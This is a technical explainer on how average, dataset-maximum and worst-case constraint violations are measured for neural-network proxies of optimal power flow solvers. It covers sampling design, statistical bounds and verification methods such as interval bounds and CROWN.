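# Worst-case and dataset-based measures of constraint violation for learned optimisation proxies

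## What is a learned optimisation proxy, and what counts as a violation?

An optimisation solver is a program that searches for the cheapest decision within a given set of limits. Electricity grid operators use one to decide how much each power station should generate, and logistics firms and manufacturers use similar programs. A learned optimisation proxy is a model, usually a neural network, that maps the data of such a problem directly to an approximate solution. It takes milliseconds, but its solution may break limits that the solver's would have met. The amount by which it breaks a limit is called a violation.

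The problems that suit a proxy are parametric: the rules stay the same and only the data change from one case to the next. Write x for the data, y for the decision and c(x, y) for its cost. The solver's task is then

minimise c(x, y) over y, subject to g(x, y) ≤ 0 and h(x, y) = 0,

where each component g_j stands for one limit and each component h_k for one equation that must hold exactly. A solver turns every x into an optimal decision y*(x). The proxy is a function f that imitates this map, so that f(x) lands close to y*(x) for a small part of the computing time. The baseline recipe, as Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, describes it, is ordinary regression: draw many inputs, let the solver find the solution of each, and train the network to minimise the average distance between its output and those solutions.

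Speed matters because the same problem is solved repeatedly. US grid operators solve the economic dispatch problem every five minutes, on a network that hardly changes between runs. Reliability studies require even more runs, and *LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for grid proxies, describes millions of what-if cases. On a synthetic test problem, *Cheap Thrills* (Nguyen, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2026) reports that proxies ran more than 40,000 times faster than the solver when a graphics processor handled 2,000 cases in one batch, and more than 100 times faster when an ordinary processor handled them one at a time. The second figure is the fairer one for an operator with a single case to solve. A current example of a proxy is Microsoft's *GridSFM*, a neural network trained on 200 grids and over half a million scenarios. It takes a grid and its loads and returns voltages,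 generator outputs and line flows in milliseconds.

Van Hentenryck reserves the term "optimisation proxy" for a network with a repair layer, a final step that adjusts the output to satisfy the constraints. Others use "surrogate" or "amortised optimisation", and also include networks without a repair layer.

### The running example: DC optimal power flow

Most published measurements concern optimal power flow (OPF), the problem of choosing generator outputs that meet demand at least cost within the limits of the grid. Its linear approximation, DC-OPF, considers only active power (the part that delivers energy) and holds all voltage magnitudes constant. The input x is the list of loads and the decision y is the list of generator outputs. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, work with three groups of constraints:

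- generation and load must balance;
- each generator must stay between its minimum and maximum output;
- the flow on each line, in either direction, must stay within the line's rating.

A fixed matrix of "power transfer distribution factors" converts generation and load into the flows. Each entry is the share of the power fed in at one bus (a connection point of the grid) that travels over one line.

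The network of Venzke and colleagues predicts every generator except one. That one, the slack generator, absorbs whatever mismatch remains:

slack output = total load − sum of the other predicted outputs.

The power balance therefore holds by construction, however bad the predictions are, and the slack generator absorbs their combined error. If eighteen generators are each predicted 1 MW too high, the slack generator has to run 18 MW below plan, which may be below its minimum. *DeepOPF+* (2020) describes how the distribution factors also turn errors in generator outputs into errors in line flows. So even when the reported balance error is zero, the mismatch may have become a breach of the slack generator's limits.

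AC-OPF, the full problem, uses the nonlinear equations of alternating current. Its decision variables also include voltage magnitudes and reactive power, which supports voltage. The problem is nonconvex, so it can have several local optima, and it is much harder to solve.

A small prediction error can violate a constraint when the best solution is exactly at a limit. Suppose a line rated at 100 MW connects generator A, which costs €20 per megawatt-hour, to a town that needs 150 MW. Generator B, at the town's end of the line, costs €50 per megawatt-hour. The best plan fills the line by running A at 100 MW and runs B at 50 MW, for €4,500 an hour. A proxy that sets A to 99 MW stays within the line's rating and wastes €30 an hour. Setting A to 101 MW is an equally small error, but it overloads the line.

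It is also cheaper, at €4,470, than any plan that respects the limits. Venzke and colleagues note that their measure of excess cost can turn negative for this reason. The effect is stark on Nguyen and colleagues' synthetic problem, where a lower objective is better. The solver averaged −2.40, and a network trained on high-quality solver solutions averaged −6.16. The network did not beat the solver, because its inequality violations, summed over the 50 constraints, averaged about 72.

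An optimal solution normally meets some limits exactly, with no margin. When a linear problem has a single best solution, that solution lies at a corner of the feasible set. With n generators and one overall balance equation, at least n − 1 generator or line limits must hold exactly at that corner. The 118-bus test grid of Venzke and colleagues has 19 generators, so at least 18 limits have no margin. Zamzam and Baker (2019), in *Learning Optimal Solutions for Extremely Fast AC Optimal Power Flow*, point out that AC-OPF solutions also often lie on the boundary of the feasible set. They train on solutions to a problem with slightly tighter voltage limits, so that a modest error stays inside the real ones. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints*, base their method on the same idea. Adding a penalty for violations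 to the training objective also reduces them, sometimes a lot, but according to Van Hentenryck the resulting model still almost always violates some constraint on cases it has not seen.

### From one constraint to one figure

For a single limit the definition is simple. The violation of constraint j at input x is

v_j(x) = max(0, g_j(x, f(x))),

which is zero when the limit holds and otherwise equals the excess. For an equation it is the absolute error, |h_k(x, f(x))|. In the example above, the line's violation is 1 MW when A runs at 101 MW and zero when A runs at 99 MW.

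Once f is trained, every input has its own list of violations, one per constraint. A test on a thousand inputs produces a thousand such lists, and a paper that reports "the violation" has reduced them to a single number. This can be done in several ways, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two proxies.

The 1 MW overload can also be expressed as 1% of the line's rating, or as 0.01 per unit (pu) on a base of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA). On a line rated at 1,000 MW, the same overload would be only 0.1%. Percentages make large and small lines comparable, while megawatts show how much power somebody has to move. A violation that looks small in per unit can be large in physical units. *A Learning-boosted Quasi-Newton Method for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020) reports a mean cost gap of only 1.16% on a 1,354-bus grid, but its mean violation of the power flow equations is 9.95 pu, which is nearly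 1,000 MVA on a 100 MVA base.

The size of a violation, whatever the unit, does not show how hard it is to fix. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *PGLearn*, a collection of datasets and evaluation tools, warn that a solution can violate its constraints only slightly and still be far from the nearest feasible point, so that repairing it takes large and perhaps costly changes. They recommend computing that distance as well, which requires solving another optimisation problem for each test case.

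Papers also differ in which constraints they count. Jin and colleagues count the power balance and line limits but leave out generator and voltage bounds, which their models' output layer already enforces. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2026), a test of GridSFM on synthetic Texas and South Carolina grids, reports separate results for power balance, thermal, voltage, angle and generator limits. The same line limit can also be a constraint in one paper and a cost in another. In *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024), Chen, Zhao and colleagues let the flow exceed a line's rating but add a penalty to the cost, as US grid operators do in their own models. They still count the overloaded solution as feasible, whereas Venzke and colleagues would count the same overload as a violation.

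The violations of the remaining constraints have to be combined. Venzke and colleagues take the largest violation over all generators, and separately over all lines. Nguyen and colleagues add up the absolute violations. Jin and colleagues take the square root of the sum of squared violations for each constraint type and average it over the test cases. They then add the types together and divide by the square root of the number of buses, so that grids of different sizes can be compared. Their score is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't give the size of a violation in megawatts.

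An average over different types of violation can be misleading. *GridSFM* (2026), the research paper on Microsoft's model, scales each violation by the range or rating of the equipment and reports a mean over four types. For one comparison model, that mean is 13.055. The four values are 52.140 for reactive power, 0.0784 for line flow, 0.0001 for voltage and zero for active generation, so the mean is essentially a quarter of the reactive-power value. The paper also reports a cost 7.92% below the reference for this model, but a lower cost is not an improvement when the solution breaks its limits so badly.

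The last choice, how to aggregate over inputs, has the largest effect. Consider two hypothetical proxies for a grid with 100 limits, each tested on 1,000 inputs. Proxy A exceeds every limit by 0.1 MW on every input. Proxy B exceeds one limit by 100 MW on one input and has no other violations.

| Reported figure | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all limits and inputs | 0.1 MW | 0.001 MW |
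| Share of limits satisfied | 0% | 99.999% |
| Share of inputs with any violation | 100% | 0.1% |
| Root of summed squares, averaged over inputs | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Mean over violated limits only | 0.1 MW | 100 MW |
| Maximum | 0.1 MW | 100 MW |

Proxy B does better than proxy A on the upper four rows and worse on the lower two. Most operators would prefer A, since 0.1 MW is within measurement error and a 100 MW overload can make them lose the line. Papers report all these kinds of figure. *High-Fidelity Machine Learning Approximations of Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2020) gives the share of bound constraints satisfied, between 98.3% and 100%, and the mean over the violated ones. With a thousand constraints, satisfying 99% still leaves ten violated in the average case. *Learning to Solve the AC-OPF using Sensitivity-Informed Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports the average number of violations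 above a tolerance of one millionth, the maximum, and the mean over all constraints and test cases. Klamkin and colleagues ask for roughly this as a standard: the mean, the maximum, the share violated and the total for each group of constraints.

The average violation also depends on which inputs are included. *GridSFM* computes violations only where a follow-up power flow calculation converges. In one row of its results, the calculation converged in 2 cases out of 100, so the violation figures exclude the other 98, which are plausibly the worst.

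### Input domain, sampling distribution and dataset

"The inputs" can mean three things. The input domain X is the set of all inputs for which the proxy is intended. Venzke and colleagues let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum, so X is a box with one dimension per load. A sampling distribution P describes how often inputs are drawn from each part of X. The dataset is a finite list of points drawn from P. Venzke and colleagues used 100,000 samples, 80% for training and 20% for testing.

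The same domain can have many distributions, and some of them almost never sample large parts of it. Suppose a grid has a hundred loads of equal size, each drawn independently and uniformly between 60% and 100% of its reference value. High and low draws cancel, so total demand stays around 80%, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. A total above 85% occurs less than once in 100,000 draws, although the domain includes the case where every load is at 100%. Klamkin and colleagues criticise independent sampling for this reason and show the narrow band of total demand that it produces on a 1,354-bus grid. They instead draw one scaling factor for the whole grid and then vary each load by up to 20% around it. For the 57-bus grid, the common factor ranges from 60% to 100%, so a single load can fall anywhere between 48% and 120% of its reference value. Venzke and colleagues also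 use a domain of "60% to 100%" for a grid of that size, but there it is the range of each individual load.

Filtering makes the dataset differ a little more from the distribution. Klamkin and colleagues keep an input for training or testing only if the solver found a solution for every version of the problem they study. It is reasonable to exclude inputs that have no feasible solution, since any answer to them violates a constraint, however good the proxy is. But a solver can also fail on an input that has a feasible solution, and a proxy in use will still receive that input.

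The input includes how the grid is described, such as the numbering of its buses. Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026), in *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, renumbered the buses of a standard 14-bus grid, which changes nothing physical, and the reactive-power prediction of the open version of GridSFM changed by 0.30 pu, or 30 megavolt-amperes reactive. For such a model, v_j(x) can depend on the bus numbering, and a domain that specifies only the loads does not specify the numbering.

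The average violation over a dataset estimates the expected violation under P, and its accuracy depends on how well the dataset represents P. The worst-case violation is the largest value of v_j(x) over all of X, including inputs that would never be drawn from P.

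## What do violation figures from held-out samples show, and what do they miss?

Held-out samples are inputs that the training procedure did not use. Suppose there are n of them, x₁ to xₙ, and let v(x) be the largest violation over all the limits under study at input x. Most published figures are versions of three measures:

- **Mean violation:** the average of v(x₁), …, v(xₙ). It estimates the expected violation under the sampling distribution.
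- **Share of infeasible cases:** the fraction of samples for which v exceeds a tolerance. It estimates how often the proxy breaks a limit.
- **Dataset maximum:** the largest of v(x₁), …, v(xₙ). It is a lower bound on the worst-case violation.

The largest violation in the dataset is a lower bound on the worst case for any sampling method, because every sample is an input in the domain. Some input outside the dataset may be worse. The mean and the share are poor indicators of rare large violations, such as proxy B's single 100 MW overload in section 1.

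The maximum violation cannot be reliably estimated from the mean. In the synthetic test of Nguyen and colleagues, the network with the mean inequality violation of about 72 had a maximum of 199, 2.8 times the mean. For DC3, a method that corrects the network's output in several steps, the mean was 0.0017 and the maximum was 0.221, about 130 times the mean. The maximum is also unstable because it depends on a single case. For FSNet, another method with a repair step, the maximum averaged 0.00013 over four training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.00016.

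### What papers mean by "maximum"

In a results table, "maximum" can mean the maximum over constraints, over test cases or over both. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven methods for DC-OPF and twelve for AC-OPF, and reports a "mean-of-max", which is the largest violation in each test case averaged over 1,000 cases. If a proxy overloads a line by 200% in one case, the reported figure rises by only 0.2 percentage points. The total score adds generator violations in per unit to line overloads as a fraction of the line's rating. For AC-OPF, this score covers only the cases in which the follow-up power flow calculation converges, which for one method on the 300-bus grid was 33 out of 1,000.

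*Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) tests networks whose layers imitate the steps of a solver and reports a maximum violation of 1.40%. According to the table's caption, all quantities are averages over 100 test instances, so the 1.40% is apparently another average of each instance's largest violation. The violation on the worst instance may be well above it.

Other papers take the maximum over test cases. Nguyen and colleagues use "worst-case" to mean the worst of 2,000 held-out cases. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) tests a repair method on a 118-bus grid with 835 constraints and states that its maximum covers all constraints and instances. Over 200 unseen instances, the maximum inequality violation was 0.026 and the mean was 0.00014. Both papers report dataset maxima, for which Venzke and colleagues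 have the best name, an "empirical lower bound" on the worst case.

Maximum violations from test sets of different sizes are not comparable, because the maximum tends to rise with the number of samples. If a proxy's error follows a normal distribution around zero, the largest of 200 draws averages about 2.7 standard deviations, and the largest of 100,000 draws averages about 4.4. The same proxy would therefore have a maximum about 60% higher in the larger test, so a low reported maximum may only reflect a small test set.

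### What a clean test proves

Suppose an engineer sets a tolerance, tests the proxy on n inputs and finds no violation above it. Let p be the true probability that a random input produces an exceedance. The chance of n clean results in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ,

which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were larger than that, a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty. So, with 95% confidence, p is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

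With 5,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. A grid operator that runs a dispatch every five minutes runs 105,120 a year, so a 0.06% rate would mean about 63 exceedances a year. The table shows the same calculation for other test sizes.

| Clean test cases | Exceedance probability still possible | Exceedances a year at one dispatch every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | about 1,600 |
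| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 315 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | about 160 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | about 63 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | about 16 |
| 315,000 | 0.001% | about 1 |

Liu and colleagues use 1,000 test cases, Nguyen and colleagues 2,000, and Venzke and colleagues 20,000. One exceedance in n tests raises the upper limit on the exceedance rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. For 5,000 tests, the higher limit is 0.095%, or about 100 exceedances a year.

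The same calculation applies to the dataset maximum. With 95% confidence, a new draw has at most a 3/n chance of exceeding the largest violation among the n samples. This bound is useful and needs no tolerance set in advance, but it limits only how often the proxy will exceed the maximum, not by how much. If one proxy breaks a limit by 5 MW in one case out of 10,000 and another breaks it by 5,000 MW just as often, both are equally likely to pass a test with 5,000 cases.

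The rule also has conditions that tests of proxies often fail to meet. One is that the draws are independent. Consecutive records from a real grid are not independent, because the load at 12:05 is nearly the same as the load at 12:00. Five thousand five-minute intervals cover only about 17 days, so a test with no violations in June is poor evidence about January. Klamkin and colleagues provide a year of synthetic data at five-minute steps for a 6,717-bus Texas grid, but they interpolate between hourly values, so the number of independent cases is far smaller than the number of rows. Because consecutive records are similar, exceedances can also cluster, and 63 in a year could all occur in one afternoon, within a little over five hours.

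The test cases must also not have been used to choose the network. Venzke and colleagues kept the weights that had the lowest error on the test set, which is a common way to stop training early. With 20,000 cases, this probably makes the network look only slightly better than it is, but the rule of three strictly requires a separate set. Their dataset maximum, computed over the training and test samples together, is still a valid lower bound.

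Most importantly, the samples must come from the distribution of inputs the proxy will receive in operation. A grid's demand is not expected to follow a uniform distribution over a box of loads, although that distribution is convenient. Liu and colleagues trained proxies for a 118-bus grid on loads with a relative standard deviation of 12%, then tested them without retraining on loads with a relative standard deviation of 25%. Prediction error, total violation and cost gap typically increased about threefold for DC-OPF and twofold for AC-OPF.

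On a heavily loaded version of the grid, a plain neural network's prediction error for DC-OPF rose from 0.711% to 78.020%, and every method had substantial violations except two that run an optimisation step after the network. This version also has different operating limits, so the worse results are partly due to a changed problem as well as unusual inputs. The milder test better shows what happens when only the loads change.

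### Why random samples miss the worst inputs

Even when the sampling distribution is the right one, the dataset maximum can be far below the worst case, and the gap tends to grow with the number of inputs. An illustrative model shows why. Suppose the error in one generator's output is the sum of d terms, one for each load, and each term is independent and uniform between −a and a. Each term has a variance of a²/3, and the variances add up. Therefore:

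- the standard deviation of the error is a√(d/3);
- the largest error in 100,000 samples is about 4.4 standard deviations, or 4.4a√(d/3);
- the worst case, with every term equal to a, is d·a;
- the ratio of the worst case to the sample maximum is √(3d)/4.4.

The ratio is about 3.9 for d = 99 and 5.6 for d = 199, which are the numbers of loads in the 118-bus and 300-bus grids used by Venzke and colleagues. They measured ratios of 6.7 and 7.7 for the generator limits on those grids.

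The gap arises because the terms in a random sample mostly cancel, whereas in the worst case they all have the same sign. A single term has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.9a, so the chance that all 99 do so at once is 0.05⁹⁹, or about 10⁻¹²⁹. Drawing ten million samples instead of 100,000 would raise the sample maximum from 4.4 to about 5.3 standard deviations, which would reduce the ratio for 99 loads only from 3.9 to about 3.2. Reducing it to 2 would take more than 10¹⁷ samples.

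The model simplifies a real network but keeps some of its structure. In any region of inputs where the same ReLUs stay active, a network is linear, so a generator's predicted output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the loads. If the loads vary independently and uniformly, and all the weights have the same size, the variation in that output is exactly the sum in the model. Real weights are unequal, which narrows the gap between random samples and the worst case. If a single load caused nearly all the variation, random samples would soon come close to the worst case. Real networks also have different linear regions across the domain, which can widen or narrow the gap.

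A safety margin widens the relative gap between the largest violation in the samples and the worst case. With d = 99 and a = 1 MW, the largest error in the samples is about 25 MW and the worst-case error is 99 MW. If the generator normally runs 20 MW below its limit, the largest violation in the samples is about 5 MW and the worst case is 79 MW, about 15 times as much. With a margin of 30 MW, the samples contain no violations, but the worst case is still 69 MW. A proxy that respects a limit in every test case may therefore still be able to violate it by a large amount.

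### Total demand hardly varies

The same cancellation keeps total demand in the narrow band described in section 1, and the band narrows as the number of loads grows. With 199 equal loads instead of 100, again drawn independently from 60% to 100%, the standard deviation of the total falls from 1.2 to 0.8 percentage points (11.5 points for a single load, divided by √199). The highest total in 100,000 samples is about 83.6%, so the dataset will not contain a system-wide peak, in which every load is near 100%.

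Venzke and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the samples more evenly. It divides the range of each load into as many slices as there are samples and uses each slice once. Every load therefore comes very close to both 60% and 100% somewhere in the dataset. But the slices of different loads are combined at random, so the highs and lows still cancel in the total.

Baù, Perbellini and Grillo (2025), in *A Principled Framework to Evaluate Quality of AC-OPF Datasets for Machine Learning*, point out that the relative spread of total load shrinks as one over the square root of the number of loads, as long as no single load dominates. Widening the range for each load increases this spread only by a constant factor. In the studies they reviewed, the most common range was 20% either side of the nominal load.

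Total demand largely determines which generators run at their limits, so a narrow band of demand produces nearly identical solutions. On the five largest grids that Baù and colleagues studied, with 500 to 4,661 buses, at least 80% of the generators had an almost constant optimal output in datasets with the 20% range. Even when each load could vary by 100% either way, at least half did. A proxy can score well on such a dataset by learning one fixed value for most generators, and its score would not measure how it performs at other levels of demand.

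### What better sampling repairs

The simplest fix is to make the loads rise and fall together. Klamkin and colleagues do this with the common scaling factor described in section 1. To set its range, they raise the reference loads in steps of 10% until the problem has no solution, and they keep the range 40 percentage points wide. The datasets therefore reach roughly the heaviest demand the grid can serve, and every level of total demand in the range is equally likely.

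Baù and colleagues reach the same goal differently, by first drawing the total demand from a uniform distribution and then sampling the individual loads within a thin slice of the domain that has this total. Their measure of how much the pattern of generators at their active-power limits varies between samples was on average 254% higher than with independent sampling over the same range.

*OPF-Learn* (Joswig-Jones, Baker and Zamzam, 2021) starts from the set of feasible inputs instead of a nominal load. It first calculates the largest load that each bus could receive, using a relaxed version of AC-OPF whose feasible set contains the true one. These maximum loads define a large convex region of candidate loads, which the method samples by repeatedly moving a random distance in a random direction. When a sample has no solution even in the relaxed problem, the method finds the nearest load that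 does and cuts away the part of the region beyond that load. It keeps the samples for which a solver finds an AC-OPF solution.

*OPF-Learn* compares its samples with those from the usual 20% range by counting active sets, the lists of limits that hold exactly at the optimal solution. In 10,000 samples for the 118-bus grid, *OPF-Learn* found 9,980 different active sets and the usual method found 2,731. For the 30-bus grid, the counts were 9,931 and 7. Networks trained on the usual datasets were also tested on the wider ones, where their mean squared error in generator output was between about 30 and 500,000 times as large as on the usual test cases. These are prediction errors, not violations, but they show that a test near the nominal load establishes little about the rest of the feasible region.

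The wider data made the networks less accurate under ordinary conditions. On ordinary cases from the 118-bus grid, the network trained on *OPF-Learn* data had about 50 times the error of the one trained on ordinary data. An operator may still prefer the *OPF-Learn* network, but how the two networks compare depends on which of the two test sets a paper reports.

It is also possible that much of the gain Joswig-Jones and colleagues reported came from a wider range of loads rather than from the sampling method. Baù and colleagues note that uniform samples from a high-dimensional convex region also cluster around a central value of total demand. When they let the ordinary method vary each load by 100% instead of 20%, *OPF-Learn* did not produce a clearly greater variety of active limits.

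None of these designs covers the whole domain. On the 118-bus grid, at least 9,960 of the 10,000 *OPF-Learn* samples had an active set that no other sample shared. Another sample would almost certainly have added a new one, so the dataset contains only a small part of the active sets in the domain. Joswig-Jones and colleagues found that the number of distinct active sets was still rising at 10,000 samples on every grid except the smallest.

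Line limits remain especially hard to test. On a 2,000-bus grid, pairs of samples from the method of Baù and colleagues differed on average in 44.5% of the generators' active-power limit states but in only 0.13% of the line-limit states. Nearly every line was in the same state in nearly every sample, so testing on this dataset provides little evidence of how a proxy behaves when different lines become congested.

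The filtering described in section 1 can also remove some of the most relevant cases, because a solver tends to have more trouble near the limit of what a grid can serve. *GridSFM* reports that on a 2,000-bus Texas grid, the solver needed 24 seconds at nominal load and 83 seconds after the load rose by less than 10%. Baù and colleagues lose fewer such inputs by letting the solver adjust the loads, at a high penalty, when the original sample has no solution. They still discard the highest and lowest levels of total demand if the solver never converges at those levels.

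Correlated sampling also improves coverage only for the combinations of loads it is designed to vary. For example, 200 equal loads, split evenly between the northern and southern halves of a grid, could be sampled with a common factor and independent variation of 20% around it, as in the datasets of Klamkin and colleagues. The total then covers its whole range, but the difference in average local variation between the two halves has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. The largest difference in 100,000 samples is about 7 points, although the domain allows 40. The flow on a line between the halves depends on this difference. Adding a separate factor for each region would help with this line, but a large grid has hundreds or thousands of lines, and the flow on each depends on a different combination of loads.

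The worst combination of loads also depends on the trained network. Where the network is linear, the worst input for a given limit sets each load to the top or bottom of its range, depending on the sign of that load's weight. Two networks trained on the same data have different weights and usually different worst inputs, so a dataset fixed before training can contain a network's worst input only by chance.

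## How is the worst-case violation defined and computed?

With v_j(x) for the violation of constraint j at input x, as in section 1, the worst-case violation of that constraint over the input domain X is

V_j(X) = max over x in X of v_j(x),

and the worst case for the whole proxy is

V(X) = max over x in X of max over j of v_j(x).

The order of the two maxima doesn't matter, so V(X) is the largest of the V_j(X), and an engineer can work through the constraints one at a time. Adding up the V_j(X), however, can give a total that no single input produces, because two lines may reach their worst overloads at different inputs.

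In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), like Venzke and colleagues, compute separate maximum violations for generators and lines. They point out that the generator maximum is taken over all generators and the whole domain.

The worst-case violation V(X) counts rare inputs as much as common ones, but it depends heavily on the choice of domain X. Enlarging X can raise V(X) but never lower it, so a worst-case figure means little unless the domain is stated.

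Venzke and colleagues limit inputs to 100% of maximum load because DC-OPF often has no feasible solution above that level. If the constraints are linear, a more precise method is to add a second decision y′ to the problem and require it to satisfy every constraint at x. The maximum then covers only inputs that have a feasible solution.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and exact values

The domain contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can find the maximum by trying them all. Two easier calculations bracket it:

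- Run the network on any input in X. The violation there is a lower bound on V(X).
- Replace the network with a simpler description that allows every output the network can produce, and possibly some it cannot. This is a relaxation, and the largest violation it allows is a certified upper bound on V(X).

The worst-case violation is known exactly only when the lower and upper bounds are equal, which means that an actual input reaches the certified upper bound. If a solver stops before then, the true value can be anywhere between the largest violation it has found and the upper bound it has proved. Only the upper bound guarantees that no input has a larger violation. A paper that reports the largest violation found before a time-out has reported a lower bound, even if it calls the figure "worst-case".

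Verification means proving statements about everything a network can output over a set of inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, call a method sound if it never confirms a false statement and complete if it also settles every question eventually. An incomplete method sometimes returns "unknown". The difference is smaller in practice because a complete method with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

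### A network small enough to check by hand

The rest of this section uses one toy network. Its building block is the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1, and could be two loads as fractions of their maximum. With s = x₁ + x₂, the output is

f(x) = 0.5s + 2·ReLU(s − 1.8) − 2·ReLU(s − 1.9),

and the limit is 1. Because the network is so small, its output is easy to write out:

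- for s up to 1.8, the output is 0.5s, which is at most 0.9;
- for s between 1.8 and 1.9, it is 2.5s − 3.6, which rises from 0.9 to 1.15;
- for s above 1.9, it is 0.5s + 0.2, which rises from 1.15 to 1.2.

The output passes the limit at s = 1.84 and peaks at (1, 1). The exact worst-case violation is therefore 0.2.

The violating inputs form a triangle in one corner of the square. Its two short sides are 0.16 long, so its area is 0.16²/2 = 0.0128, or 1.28% of the domain. If all inputs are equally likely, 100 random tests miss the triangle with probability 0.9872¹⁰⁰, or 28%. For the mean violation, let t = 2 − s measure how far s is below its maximum. Near the corner t has density t, so the mean is

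∫₀^0.1 (0.2 − 0.5t)·t dt + ∫_0.1^0.16 (0.4 − 2.5t)·t dt = 0.00083 + 0.00054 ≈ 0.0014.

The worst case is about 146 times the mean.

### Gradient search

The search for inputs with large violations that needs the least computation starts at a point in the domain and repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the violation. Automatic differentiation computes that direction with about as much computation as one training step. If a move leaves the domain, the search projects the input back onto it. When the domain is a box of loads, the projection just clips each load to its range.

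The search should not climb v_j itself. Wherever the limit holds, v_j is zero and so is its gradient, so a search that starts there never moves. In the toy network that would happen at 98.72% of starting points. The right quantity is the unclipped margin

m_j(x) = g_j(x, f(x)),

which is negative when there is room to spare. For the toy network it is f(x) − 1. Each step is then

x ← clip(x + η·∇m(x)),

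where η is the step size. Starting from (0.25, 0.7) with η = 0.2, the gradient is 0.5 for each input, so each one rises by 0.1 per step. After three steps x₂ has reached 1 and clipping holds it there. After six steps s is 1.85, where the output is steeper, and the seventh step reaches (1, 1). The search has found a violation of 0.2, which happens to be the exact worst case, but it has no way of showing that.

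A small change to the network makes the same search fail. Let the output be 0.9 − 0.1s + 3·ReLU(s − 1.8). At (1, 1) this equals 1.3, a violation of 0.3. But for s below 1.8 the output falls as s rises, so small uphill steps from 98% of random starts lead away from the bad corner to (0, 0), where the output is 0.9. The usual defence is to use many starting points. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a leading verification program, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) run the search on a large batch of candidates before attempting any proof, since a single bad input rules out a proof. Using many starting points works less well when the bad region is a tiny part of a space with a hundred dimensions.

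*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger local search. It writes the input of each ReLU as p − q, where p and q are non-negative and their product is zero, so that p is exactly the unit's output. A general nonlinear solver then searches for the worst input. Every feasible point corresponds to a real run of the network, up to a very small numerical tolerance, so its value is a valid lower bound on V(X). (*E-Globe* minimises a safety margin, so there the value is an upper bound on the minimum margin.) On image classifiers, the method found considerably worse cases than gradient search. It is still a local method, so it cannot rule out larger violations at inputs it has not reached.

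### Interval bounds

The simplest way to compute a certified upper bound is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. At each linear step, the largest possible result comes from multiplying each positive weight by the upper end of its input's range and each negative weight by the lower end, then adding the products and any bias. A ReLU sets any negative end of the range to zero.

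In the toy network, s lies between 0 and 2. The inputs of the two ReLUs therefore lie in [−1.8, 0.2] and [−1.9, 0.1], and their outputs in [0, 0.2] and [0, 0.1]. The largest possible output is

0.5·2 + 2·0.2 − 2·0 = 1.4,

so the certified upper bound on the violation is 0.4, twice the true value. The calculation combines a first unit at its maximum with a second unit at zero. No input produces that combination, because both units depend on the same s and the first reaches 0.2 only when the second reaches 0.1. Intervals keep no record of such links.

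Vorobyov and Ilyushin show the same loss in an example without any ReLU. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, then (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives each bracket the range [−2, 2], so it gives the sum the range [−4, 4].

The errors grow with depth. In one experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to use intervals for some hidden units instead of the tighter linear bounds described below. This shifted the final bounds by up to 5.6 on a network with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 on one with six. However, intervals are exact for the first layer as long as each input varies independently within its range, and they require almost no computation.

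### Linear bounds and CROWN

A tighter method tracks how each unit depends on the input. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, then combines the lines into one linear function of the input that the network's output cannot exceed. CROWN is the best-known version. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applies it to grid proxies.

Take a ReLU with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Its output is never above the line that joins the two ends of its graph,

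ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

and never below αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the toy network, the first ReLU has a positive weight, so an upper bound on the output needs the upper line. With l = −1.8 and u = 0.2, that line works out to 0.1s. The second ReLU has a negative weight and needs the lower line, α(s − 1.9). Together they give

f(x) ≤ 0.5s + 2·0.1s − 2α(s − 1.9) = (0.7 − 2α)s + 3.8α.

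The right-hand side is linear in s, so its maximum is at s = 0 or s = 2. Every slope gives a valid bound, but some are much better than others:

| Slope α | Largest value of the linear bound | Certified upper bound on the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4, at s = 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | 1.33, at every s | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3.8, at s = 0 | 2.8 |

Plain CROWN sets the slopes by a fixed rule. A common rule uses a slope of 0 for a unit whose range is mostly negative, as here, so the bound on this network is no tighter than the one from intervals. α-CROWN refines this by adjusting the slopes with gradient steps to make the bound as tight as possible, which gives 0.33. The remaining excess of 0.13 comes from using straight lines, so no choice of slope removes it.

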